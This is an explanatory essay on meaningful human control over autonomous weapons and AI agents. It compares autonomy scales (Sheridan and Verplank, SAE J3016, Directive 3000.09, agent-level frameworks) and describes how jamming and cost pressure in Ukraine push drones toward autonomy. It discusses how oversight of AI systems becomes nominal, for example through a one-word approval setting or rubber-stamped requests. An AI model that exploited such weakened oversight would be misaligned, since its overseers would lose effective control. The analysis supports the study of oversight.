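# Autonomy levels and the gradual or abrupt loss of human control over AI systems

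## What human control of a machine consists of

Machines steer cars, trade shares, write software and pick targets for weapons, and in each field they do more of the work without a person than they did a few years ago. A machine's autonomy level is a grade on a scale, based on which parts of a task it does without a human. People disagree about what happens to human control as that level rises. Some expect it to fade gradually, while others expect it to hold up well and then fail all at once. Stating that disagreement properly requires some idea of what control consists of. An armed drone is a convenient first example, because a single drone can be operated under most of the arrangements that people argue about.

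Suppose a drone has two modes. In one, a pilot on the ground flies it over a video link and presses a key to strike. In the other, the pilot sends it to an area and leaves it there. Software compares the camera picture with stored profiles of military vehicles, and the drone dives at the first match. Weapons that find their own targets already exist. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen cites the Saker Scout, a drone used by Ukraine that can reportedly identify 64 types of military object, and the Harpy, which circles an area until it detects a radar that fits its criteria and then flies into it.

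A human is in the loop if a drone cannot strike until its pilot approves that strike. A human is on the loop if the drone strikes by itself while the pilot watches and can stop it. If nobody can step in before the strike takes effect, the human is out of the loop. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some weapons of this kind, prefers the term "off the loop". All three can occur on one flight if the pilot approves the first strike, supervises the second, and loses the radio link before the third.

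An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses nearly this wording and includes weapons that an operator can override, so an autonomous weapon can have a human on the loop. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), operators supervise almost all such weapons in real time and can intervene, and militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships.

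The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person sits in a sequence of events, but not whether that person can intervene effectively. A pilot is "on the loop" whether they have ten seconds to act and a clear picture of the situation or half a second and a frozen screen.

### Meaningful human control

In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, called on the UK government to regulate them and asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces its later spread to automated driving and robot-assisted surgery. The UN expert group now writes "context-appropriate human judgment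 and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses the older phrase, and the full title of its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), includes "meaningful human control over the use of force".

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on well before anyone had worked out what it meant. Later writers keep returning to the account that two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gave in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrowed from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action, in the sense that matters for blame, if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in trouble in the street but cannot go out to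 help recognises a reason without being able to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which humans act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to vary with the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so the system must also detect the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is counterfactual: the system would detect children at the target if and only if they were there, and its behaviour would change if the commander's reasons changed. Accurate results in practice are not enough. For example, one image classifier separated wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

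The tracing condition requires that any outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who properly understood the system and the moral weight of using it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver who cannot steer may still be responsible for a crash, because the driver chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who never checked whether an automatic collision-avoidance system would allow an override may be responsible for a collision that the pilot could no longer prevent.

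The reasons that a system tracks can be those of a designer or a lawmaker as well as those of the operator. Calvert uses this to place people at different distances from the machine, with a driver close to it and a regulator far away, each having some control. A system can meet both conditions for human control and still serve an immoral purpose, because control doesn't require good aims.

In its hunting mode, the drone can fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. A commander would call off a strike on a tank whose crew had surrendered. If the software matches only hull shapes, the surrender doesn't change what the drone does, so tracking fails. Tracing also fails if only the engineers know about this limitation and the commander has been told just that the drone recognises tanks.

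Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition. Wood thinks the condition is too strict. A thermostat set to 72°F cannot respond to a visitor's medical need for a warmer room, but its owner still controls the temperature and is at fault for forgetting that need if the visitor falls ill. Wood is right that using control badly differs from lacking it. But the thermostat is an easy case because its owner can foresee nearly everything it might do, whereas the commander of a hunting drone can do so only if someone has first made the drone's surroundings almost as simple as an office.

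### Nominal and effective control

Both sides of that argument accept that a person may have a button and still control nothing. Nominal control is the control that rules, job titles or interface buttons assign to a person. Effective control is what the person can exercise with the time, information, skill and authority available. Most of these conditions appear in *Meaningful Human Command*, where Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) identify what existing definitions of meaningful human control share: training, clear information, a working means of intervening, enough time to use it, a predictable machine and a system of accountability.

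We can examine the requirements for human control by removing them one at a time from an example in which a pilot is on the loop, with a cancel button and a ten-second countdown before each strike.

Without authority, the pilot can see the drone lock on to a school bus and press cancel, but the drone will continue its dive. This could happen because the software gives priority to its own classification or because a standing order reserves cancellation for a headquarters that is not answering. In Liu and Xu's medical example, a doctor who disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion needs a way to change the result, and the changed result must take effect.

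If information is missing, the pilot can press the button but has no grounds for doing so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. The missing information may be about the machine as well as the target. Schraagen describes a coalition commander who must decide whether to use an AI system from another country. The commander asks whether anyone has tested it thoroughly and is told yes, but still does not know whether the tests resembled this battle.

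Time is the easiest of the four to measure. A pilot who needs twelve seconds to study the picture cannot make an informed decision during a ten-second countdown, however good the picture is. Extra work also reduces the time available for each decision. When six ten-second countdowns run at once, one pilot has under two seconds for each.

Operators can lose skill without any change in the display or the rules. A pilot who has not had to pick out a decoy for a year may look at a clear image for the full ten seconds, miss the decoy, and let the strike go ahead. Schraagen draws on older automation research to argue that the better an automated system works, the less likely its operators are to manage when they have to take over.

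Meeting one requirement well does little to make up for falling short on another. An extra minute to decide does not help a pilot whose cancel signal never reaches the drone. Effective control is therefore about as good as the weakest of the four requirements. A rule that guarantees authority alone can leave a person in control in name only, and that person may still be blamed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that such blame may be unfair and that courts may struggle to enforce it.

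### Control before launch or during the attack

Some machines, such as a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, leave no time for a decision during the action. Wood makes the fullest case that people can still control them by deciding enough beforehand. The user can restrict what the weapon carries and how far it flies, set it to switch off after an hour, choose the place and time of the attack, and define the profile that a target must match. He imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this keeps it away from farms and building sites, or launches it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be driving their machines. Wood adds that requiring direct control over every attack would rule out anti-missile defences that hardly anyone objects to, and would cast doubt on fire-and-forget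 missiles and long-range artillery.

Schraagen reaches a similar view by looking at how militaries choose targets, which can take hundreds of people months. He argues that a Tomahawk cruise missile programmed by such a staff may comply better with the laws of war than a weapon controlled by one operator who has too little time and too much information.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* holds that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while a weapon is in use, and that militaries may have to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed. The philosopher Linda Eggert, whom Schraagen quotes, argues that someone who sets a weapon to attack enemy fighters does not thereby control which individual it later picks. Schraagen answers that a weapon with such a gap between programming and attack cannot have been properly tested. That reply seems weak, since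 he also lists tests that do not represent the conditions of use as a classic problem.

The ICRC makes clear that control of an autonomous weapon depends largely on how well its user can foresee events. The user does not pick the particular target or the exact time and place, and so must judge before activation that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole period. This is feasible for a military radar, which will still be a military object in an hour, but a soldier may surrender or collapse wounded between activation and strike. The size of the area and the length of the period also matter. A drone that hunts for six hours over 100 square kilometres may run the same software as one that hunts for ten minutes over one square kilometre, but it covers 3,600 times as much area multiplied by time, and its user has to anticipate what might turn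 up in all of it.

Control set in advance seems real when the limits are tight and the target's status is stable, and it weakens as the limits loosen or the status becomes less stable. Wood himself excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, and he assumes that users act in good faith. The ICRC wants both strict limits and supervision by someone who can intervene in time.

### Command instead of control

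Hepworth and colleagues would speak of meaningful human command instead of control. In the Australian doctrine they follow, command covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decisions and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. Their model is mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the method. A machine under such command would act by itself within the commander's intent. This has practical advantages, because an enemy can jam the link needed for continuous supervision, and having a human direct each step loses the speed that made the machine attractive.

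Both points are fair, but the comparison with a subordinate officer is weak. Hepworth and colleagues compare six principles of mission command with an assessment of what machines can do. The answer is "no" for mutual trust, "yes and no" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative, and a plain "yes" only for the acceptance of risk. A lieutenant ordered to clear a bridge knows without being told that the order does not cover firing on the refugees crossing it. The commander of a machine has to find out beforehand how the machine will interpret the order, which takes information and skill that a change of title does not supply. Command in this sense is control set in advance with looser limits, and it can be just as nominal.

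### Gradual and abrupt loss

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on the loss of control over AI for seldom defining control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires the freedom to change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and parts whose goals agree with those of the whole.

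Control in this sense comes in degrees, and people at different levels can have or lose it separately. A pilot whose link fails has lost control of one strike, while the battalion commander may still control the battle, and one can also ask whether a whole society has control. A person can lose control without anyone else gaining it. A pilot overwhelmed by false alarms has lost some control, even though the alarm system has no aims.

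Loss of control is gradual when effective control shrinks in small steps. It is abrupt when effective control falls from adequate to near zero within one event or one small change of conditions. Imagine a test in which the drone locks on to the wrong vehicle 100 times and the pilot tries to cancel each strike. The loss is gradual if the pilot, after practicing less and paying less attention, stops 95 strikes in the first year, 80 in the second and 60 in the third. The loss is abrupt if the pilot stops 95 strikes with a five-second countdown, 94 with four seconds and only 3 with three seconds, because reading the picture takes about three and a half seconds. Nominal control stays the same in both cases because the button and the rules do not change.

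The causes that Chin and colleagues list could produce both gradual and abrupt losses of control. Goals diverge and unused skills decay over months, whereas a sensor can fail outright and a rush of small disturbances can overwhelm an operator at once. Whether a loss is gradual or abrupt also depends on whose control is being considered. A pilot who loses a drone has suffered an abrupt loss, but for an army with thousands of drones the same event may be one small step in a long decline. A slow cause can also have a sudden effect, as when a skill decays for two years without consequence until the first emergency that requires it. We therefore have to specify a person and a task before we can say whether effective control declines gradually or abruptly as autonomy rises.

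## Scales that grade autonomy and what they leave out

Determining whether human control falls as autonomy rises requires a way to tell when autonomy has risen. Engineers and officials have written scales of autonomy since the 1970s, for undersea robots, cars, weapons and, more recently, software. The scales measure different things, so a machine that ranks above another on one scale can rank below it on a different one.

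### Ten levels for a single decision

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), two engineers at MIT, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. An operator on a ship reaches an underwater robot over a slow acoustic link and cannot steer every movement by hand, so a computer has to make some of the decisions. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways of dividing one decision between the two. In the shortened wording that later writers mostly use, the computer:

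1. offers no help, so the human decides and does everything;
2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the human approves;
6. gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, and then always tells the human;
8. acts, and tells the human only if the human asks;
9. acts, and tells the human only if it decides to;
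10. decides everything and ignores the human.

Between levels 5 and 7, the computer goes from needing the operator's approval before it acts to informing the operator afterwards. At level 5 it waits for approval, so nothing happens if the operator is asleep. At level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time, so a sleeping operator no longer prevents it. At level 7 the operator has no chance to stop the action, even if awake. These three levels correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop, respectively. Levels 8 to 10 mainly change what the operator learns afterwards, which matters more for the next action than for the current one.

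### Four functions with a grade each

Sheridan returned to the scale in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. Their paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, points out that the ten levels mostly cover choosing and acting, although machines also automate seeing and interpreting. They divided a task into four functions and graded each from low to high:

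- acquiring information, as when a drone's camera scans a road;
- analysing it, as when software labels a shape as a tank;
- selecting an action, as when the software ranks the tank above a truck;
- carrying the action out, as when the drone dives.

The result is a profile instead of a single number. One of their examples is THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. It heavily automates the first three functions and leaves the last, launching an interceptor, under human control. A single grade for THAAD could not show both the heavy automation and the human control over launch.

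Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also describe how a designer should choose the levels. The designer proposes a level for each function, works out how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skill, and then considers how reliable the machine is and how much harm its mistakes could do. They thought that a reliable machine could safely do most of the gathering and analysis of information, but that decisions should be less automated when mistakes could have serious consequences.

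That advice has a weak point, because the early functions shape the later ones. Suppose software sifts 100 vehicles and shows an officer three of them as possible targets. The officer chooses freely among the three but has no influence over the 97 that the software dropped. The officer's function still gets a low grade for automation on the profile. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), written at the US National Defense University, describes this effect in early military decision-support systems, where options curated by a machine narrow what people consider before any human review starts.

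### The six driving levels

SAE International, a society of automotive engineers, published its standard J3016 in 2014 and last revised it in 2021. The standard's levels of driving automation depend on who steers and brakes, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works everywhere or only in set conditions.

At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A level 2 system handles both while the driver keeps watching. At level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in dry weather, and the driver must take over when prompted. A level 4 system also works only in certain conditions, but it can stop the car safely if nobody takes over. A level 5 system is not limited to certain conditions.

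Drivers do not approve each movement of the wheel, so the equivalent of Sheridan and Verplank's break lies between levels 2 and 3, where the human is allowed to stop watching. The move from level 4 to level 5 is a different kind of change, because a passenger in a level 4 taxi well inside its service area has as much control as a passenger in a level 5 taxi on the same street.

J3016 deliberately grades nominal control, in the sense used earlier, and is unusually explicit about this limit. The standard defines a person's role as the one the design assigns, whatever the person is doing. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and the car remains at level 1. The manufacturer sets the level according to what it designed the feature to do.

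### The weapon categories of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is better known by its number, Directive 3000.09. It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A weapon is semi-autonomous if the intention is that it engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
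- It is autonomous, in the sense already given, if it can select targets itself.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also lets an operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Weapons in all three categories must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No official document defines "appropriate". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 American statement at the United Nations that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment changes with the setting. The 2023 revision barely changed the central definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision removed the word "human" before "operator", but the new text defines an operator as a person.

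The directive determines which weapons need extra approval but does not ban any type of weapon, as Lawfare has explained. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else breaks off or requests more input. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, the weapon must go through both stages again.

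Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which anyone intends them to be autonomous;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by hitting equipment, such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

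These exemptions depend partly on purpose, so two weapons with identical autonomy can get different treatment. A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles needs no senior review, while a supervised drone that hunts for tanks does. On the other scales here, a machine's purpose does not affect its grade. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notification of such waivers.

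The category therefore determines whether senior officials review a weapon. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) argued that the exemption for semi-autonomous systems permitted any weapon that officials could classify as semi-autonomous, including weapons designed to kill people. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet inferred that either no programme had met the criteria for review or those that did had received waivers.

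Fitting a weapon into the exempt class may not be hard, because "semi-autonomous" is defined by what somebody intends, while "autonomous" is defined by what the weapon can do. A drone whose software could find and hit vehicles unaided, but whose manual instructs operators to pick each one, plausibly meets both definitions. For homing missiles that lock on only after launch, the grade depends on how carefully crews work. The Department of Defense counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

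The limits of "specific target group" are also uncertain. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Tan imagines a brigade launching a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected. If they are not, the swarm became autonomous during the flight, even though its software did not change.

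*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, makes a broader criticism. It argues that people apply the directive to the aircraft, while software earlier in the process increasingly picks the target. A typical strike with a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. If software merges the sensor feeds, chooses the target and assigns the drone, the pilot may still fly the whole way by hand, and the drone will still count as remotely operated. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets. Its larger aim is for the United States to field such software sooner, but its point about definitions also holds for people who oppose that aim.

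In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum accuses earlier administrations of slowing AI adoption with bureaucracy. It also requires that military AI be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct what a system does. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite that compressed testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. The deadline fell on 3 September, and twenty days later *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review before development and before fielding as a current requirement.

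### Scales for AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal. The most developed scale for agents grades the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) explains it by giving one agent the same request at every level: help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The model, tools and computer also stay the same.

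At level 1 the user is an operator who plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant who can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.

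At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments and contacts the user only when it needs a password or sign-off on a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Within level 4, notice replaces approval one type of action at a time. The user can list in advance which actions need consent, and the agent takes all others without asking. Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential, and that bored users may approve requests without scrutiny.

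An earlier scale, in *Levels of AGI* by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), names its levels after the AI's role. Level 0 has no AI, and at the levels above it the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. The terms this scale shares with Feng's are easy to confuse. Morris's "consultant" is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, near the bottom of the scale, while Feng's is a human, with the AI running the project.

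### Capability and permission

Morris and colleagues grade performance separately, on a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman". In their view, greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but not compulsory, so a superhuman system could still serve as a tool. Feng and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as something a developer decides for a given set of abilities. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey from Duke University, instead defines autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance.

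The two definitions can put the same agent at opposite ends of a scale. A strong coding agent that must ask for approval before every command has high autonomy if autonomy is a capacity, but low autonomy if it is a design choice. Separate grades for capability (what a system could do alone) and permission (what its owner lets it do alone) are clearer. Permission can exceed capability, as with a crude email filter that deletes messages without asking anyone and is wrong about a tenth of them. The filter's owner loses control through its errors. When capability far exceeds permission, errors may be rare, but only a setting or a rule keeps the system from doing more alone.

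One way to measure permission is to inspect an agent's code. Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, proposed scoring the code that surrounds an agent's model for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. An inspector would look for the tools the agent can call and the points at which the program stops for a human. This is cheap and safe because nobody has to run the agent. Feng and colleagues accept it as a first pass but object that it misses how user and agent interact. Code may contain an approval step that the agent hardly ever reaches, or reaches so often that the user stops reading the requests.

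Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent with a person on standby. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen pass rate, it is rated level 5. If not, the person gives approvals in the next round, advice in the one after that, and so on, until the agent passes. The agent's level is based on the least help it needed to pass.

This test is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because needing little help depends mostly on ability. Design also affects the result, since an agent that always stops for consent would fail the solo round. But an agent that consults its user whenever one is present, and manages well enough when nobody answers, would score level 5 even though its developer designed it for level 3.

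### A scale with a column for the person's state of mind

Annett and Giordano's scale is the only one of these that includes effects on the human's thinking. It has five levels for military AI: assistive, advisory, supervisory, conditional and high autonomy. For each level, they give a human role, a cognitive effect, an operational risk and a remedy. At level 2, the machine's way of framing a problem begins to influence people before they deliberate. At level 3, people pass mental work to the machine and engage less deeply, and the remedy is to force reviews at set points. At level 4, the machine's record of reliability leads people to defer to it. At level 5, human judgment is entirely absent at the point of action.

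They argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, and that higher autonomy alone does not raise it. Yet their table is organized by autonomy and lists one cognitive effect for each level, which would mean that every officer at level 3 is equally inattentive. A scale of engagement, with autonomy as a secondary column, would probably fit their argument better. The table gives no measurements for these effects, so they are best read as hypotheses to test.

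| Scale | What it grades | Steps | Where a person stops approving or watching each act | What the grade leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | One decision | 10 | Levels 5 to 7 | Sensing, analysis and the stakes |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Four functions | A profile | Depends on the grades for selecting and carrying out actions | How early functions limit later choices |
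| SAE J3016 | Who drives, watches and takes over | 6 | Levels 2 to 3 | Whether the driver is in fact watching |
| Department of Defense | Who selects the target | 3 categories | Semi-autonomous to autonomous | Targeting software behind the weapon |
| Morris and colleagues | Who leads the work | 6 | Levels 4 to 5 | Which actions need consent |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role by design | 5 | Within level 4 | Whether the user reads the requests |
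| Annett and Giordano | System function and human role | 5 | Levels 3 to 4 | Differences between people at one level |

### Grading a coding agent and a loitering munition

A coding agent might read and edit files in a company's software repository and run tests without consulting anyone, showing each change as it goes. It would need consent before releasing code to customers, and the developer could interrupt it at any time.

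A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target. A commander might give it an area of 100 square kilometres, a two-hour limit and a target profile that matches mobile missile launchers. If the drone found a match, it would start a ten-second countdown, during which an operator could cancel the strike.

The coding agent is at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for its edits, because it acts and then informs the developer, and at level 5 for releases. The munition is at level 6, so the coding agent ranks as more autonomous for most of what it does.

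Feng's scale ranks the two in the opposite order. The developer is an approver, which makes the agent level 4. The munition's operator can only stop it, not redirect or advise it, so the operator's role is closest to that of the level 5 observer, who has an off-switch. Feng and colleagues did not write their scale for weapons, but the roles apply fairly well. Even the agent's grade is a little uncertain, since a developer who can take over the keyboard has a power that belongs to level 2.

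Annett and Giordano's table also puts the munition higher than the agent. The agent carries out constrained tasks under supervision, which is level 3, while the munition selects and attacks within a defined mission, which is level 4. But level 4 places the human's authority upstream, in design and authorisation, and this operator has a cancel button, so the operator's role fits level 3 even though the munition fits level 4.

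The scales disagree because Sheridan and Verplank graded autonomy in a single act, while the two newer scales grade it across a whole assignment. None of the three measures whether anyone can undo the act. A developer who dislikes an edit can restore the old file in a minute, so notice afterwards gives nearly as much control as approval beforehand. An operator notified after a missile strike cannot reverse it. A person may well have more effective control over a level 7 editing tool than over a level 6 weapon.

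Directive 3000.09 does not cover the coding agent. It would class the munition as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and require the senior review, because the munition is used to attack rather than defend. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a munition that waits for the right moment to hit a target chosen by a person does not count as autonomous. A munition with the same hardware and explosive would therefore not count if the commander had picked out one particular launcher in a satellite photograph and set it to wait for that launcher.

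### One system at several levels

Both examples have more than one level because they do more than one thing. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objected to levels in general on these grounds. It found that they encouraged people to think of a vehicle as having one fixed grade, when the division of work between human and machine changes from task to task and over the course of a mission. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, makes a similar objection to the Pentagon's own categories. Many existing weapons fit several of them depending on their mode, including C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells.

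Changing the mode can take seconds. Early versions of AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, had a setting with three values: ALWAYS, TERMINATE and NEVER. ALWAYS made the program turn to a human at every exchange, and changing that one word to NEVER, which meant it never did so, could move an agent from level 5 on the 1978 scale to level 7 or beyond. The munition can move just as far without an edit. If jamming cuts its link and the software continues the countdown, the operator can neither cancel the strike nor learn of it.

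The directive handles modes better than most scales because it requires the same approval for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as for one that is always autonomous. Other scales could usefully borrow this rule by grading a system on both the level at which it normally runs and the highest level it can reach through a change of setting or the loss of a link. Even then, the grade may not last. Wood and Hamilton point out that armies have good reason to retrain a weapon's software on fresh battlefield data, that small changes in the data can alter the software's behaviour considerably, and that testing can take longer than producing the next version.

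### Equal steps and unequal losses of control

The steps on an autonomy scale from 1 to 10 do not represent equal losses of control. Suppose, for example, that a machine proposes 100 harmful actions, and the operator has time to look at 60 and recognises 54 of them as harmful.

The number of harmful actions rises from 6 to 100 between levels 5 and 7. At level 5, the operator wrongly approves 6 proposals, and the 40 that nobody looked at never go ahead. At level 6, those 40 go ahead by default, which makes 46. At level 7, all 100 go ahead. The number stays at 100 at levels 8 and 9, but the operator has less chance of finding out and repairing the damage.

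This apparent evidence that control disappears abruptly depends on the operator as much as on the level. Another operator might approve almost everything after a glance and stop only 5 of the 100 harmful actions. Then 95 would go ahead at levels 5 and 6, and all 100 at level 7. Removing this operator's power of approval changes little because they had already lost most of their effective control while the official level stayed the same.

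A jump of two levels may be disastrous or change almost nothing in practice. Telling which would require a record of the problems operators catch, and none of the scales requires one. Operators may also not know what their role is. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues (2026), who found that some users of AI agents misunderstood when they needed to take over. For such users, a grade of "approver" or "collaborator" describes the role they were assigned, not what they actually do.

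### Why people keep using levels

The best reason to keep levels is that they make an agent's autonomy a deliberate choice instead of something that gradually increases by default. Feng and colleagues point out that their example agent is useful at all five levels with exactly the same abilities, although people often talk as if a more capable agent must be left alone more. A developer who picks level 4 has therefore made a choice and can be expected to defend it. A user who wants to learn to code may be better off at level 1, even with a brilliant agent. Annett and Giordano likewise want commanders to adjust the level to the mission, with more human involvement where the risks are high.

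Levels are also useful for writing rules, which need clearer boundaries than a phrase like "fairly automated" provides. The US road safety regulator has used SAE's levels since 2021 to specify which crashes companies must report. Directive 3000.09 needs a boundary to determine which weapons go to senior officials, and Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may run. Such rules can work with a crude category as long as people apply it consistently.

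Assigning a system a level does not prove that a person is in control of it. Of the schemes here, the directive comes closest to requiring a check. Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials must verify that its interfaces and training have been shown to let operators exercise judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review on the ground that a human selects the target, even though the human's ability to do so matters most for these weapons. The services must still train and certify the operators of semi-autonomous weapons.

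## How tactical and commercial pressure raises autonomy

People may choose an autonomy level deliberately, but they are often losing drones, money or customers when they do. Tactical pressure is the immediate advantage, in a fight or a market, of handing more decisions to machines. Most of the current evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies have strong reasons to automate. The main ones are jamming, speed, a shortage of operators, cost, and the fear that a rival has already automated. Each reduces human control in a different way.

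### Jamming

Pilots steer small attack drones by radio, so an enemy can cut off both the picture and the steering by jamming the right frequencies. The usual solution is last-stage guidance, in which the pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen, and software then steers the final approach even if the link fails. CEPA describes a strike by a Ukrainian brigade in which the drone kept its lock on a Russian vehicle despite a patchy link and dived at it. According to the newsletter Trench Art, this guidance spread among short-range drones in 2025 and among longer-range, fixed-wing ones in 2026.

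The gain seems large. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study relies on interviews with manufacturers as well as officers, and notes that precision is not very high. The improvement comes partly from making up for unskilled pilots, so the figures do not measure the effect of jamming alone.

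With last-stage guidance, the pilot still chooses the target but may lose the chance to change their mind. CSIS reports that software used to recognise targets from 300 metres and now does so from about a kilometre in combat. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. If the link fails just after the software locks on, the longer range therefore means more time in which the pilot cannot stop the attack, even if the target surrenders or a bus passes.

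Some drones take over from the operator earlier. The Ukrainian defence ministry says an operator controls its long-range drones until they reach a designated area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, 2026). If so, the last human decision may be the choice of an area rather than a particular vehicle to attack.

Commanders can lose control of a jammed weapon even if they refuse to automate it. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn (2026), in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, mention a Ukrainian sea drone that electronic warfare sent off course and that exploded in a Romanian port. Under heavy jamming, a commander often has to choose between handing control to the weapon's software and risking losing it to the jamming.

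A better link can keep a person in control. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. But the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), while a radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Ukraine also uses Starlink, a satellite service that is very hard to jam and that Russian forces can no longer use. Jamming therefore gives Russia more reason than Ukraine to automate.

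Jamming makes up roughly 10% of the effort to counter drones, according to an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps interviewed in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. The rest includes nets, shotguns and interceptor drones. However, the officer's unit flies drones with satellite links, so jamming may affect it less than most units.

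### How a small rise in jamming can reverse the choice

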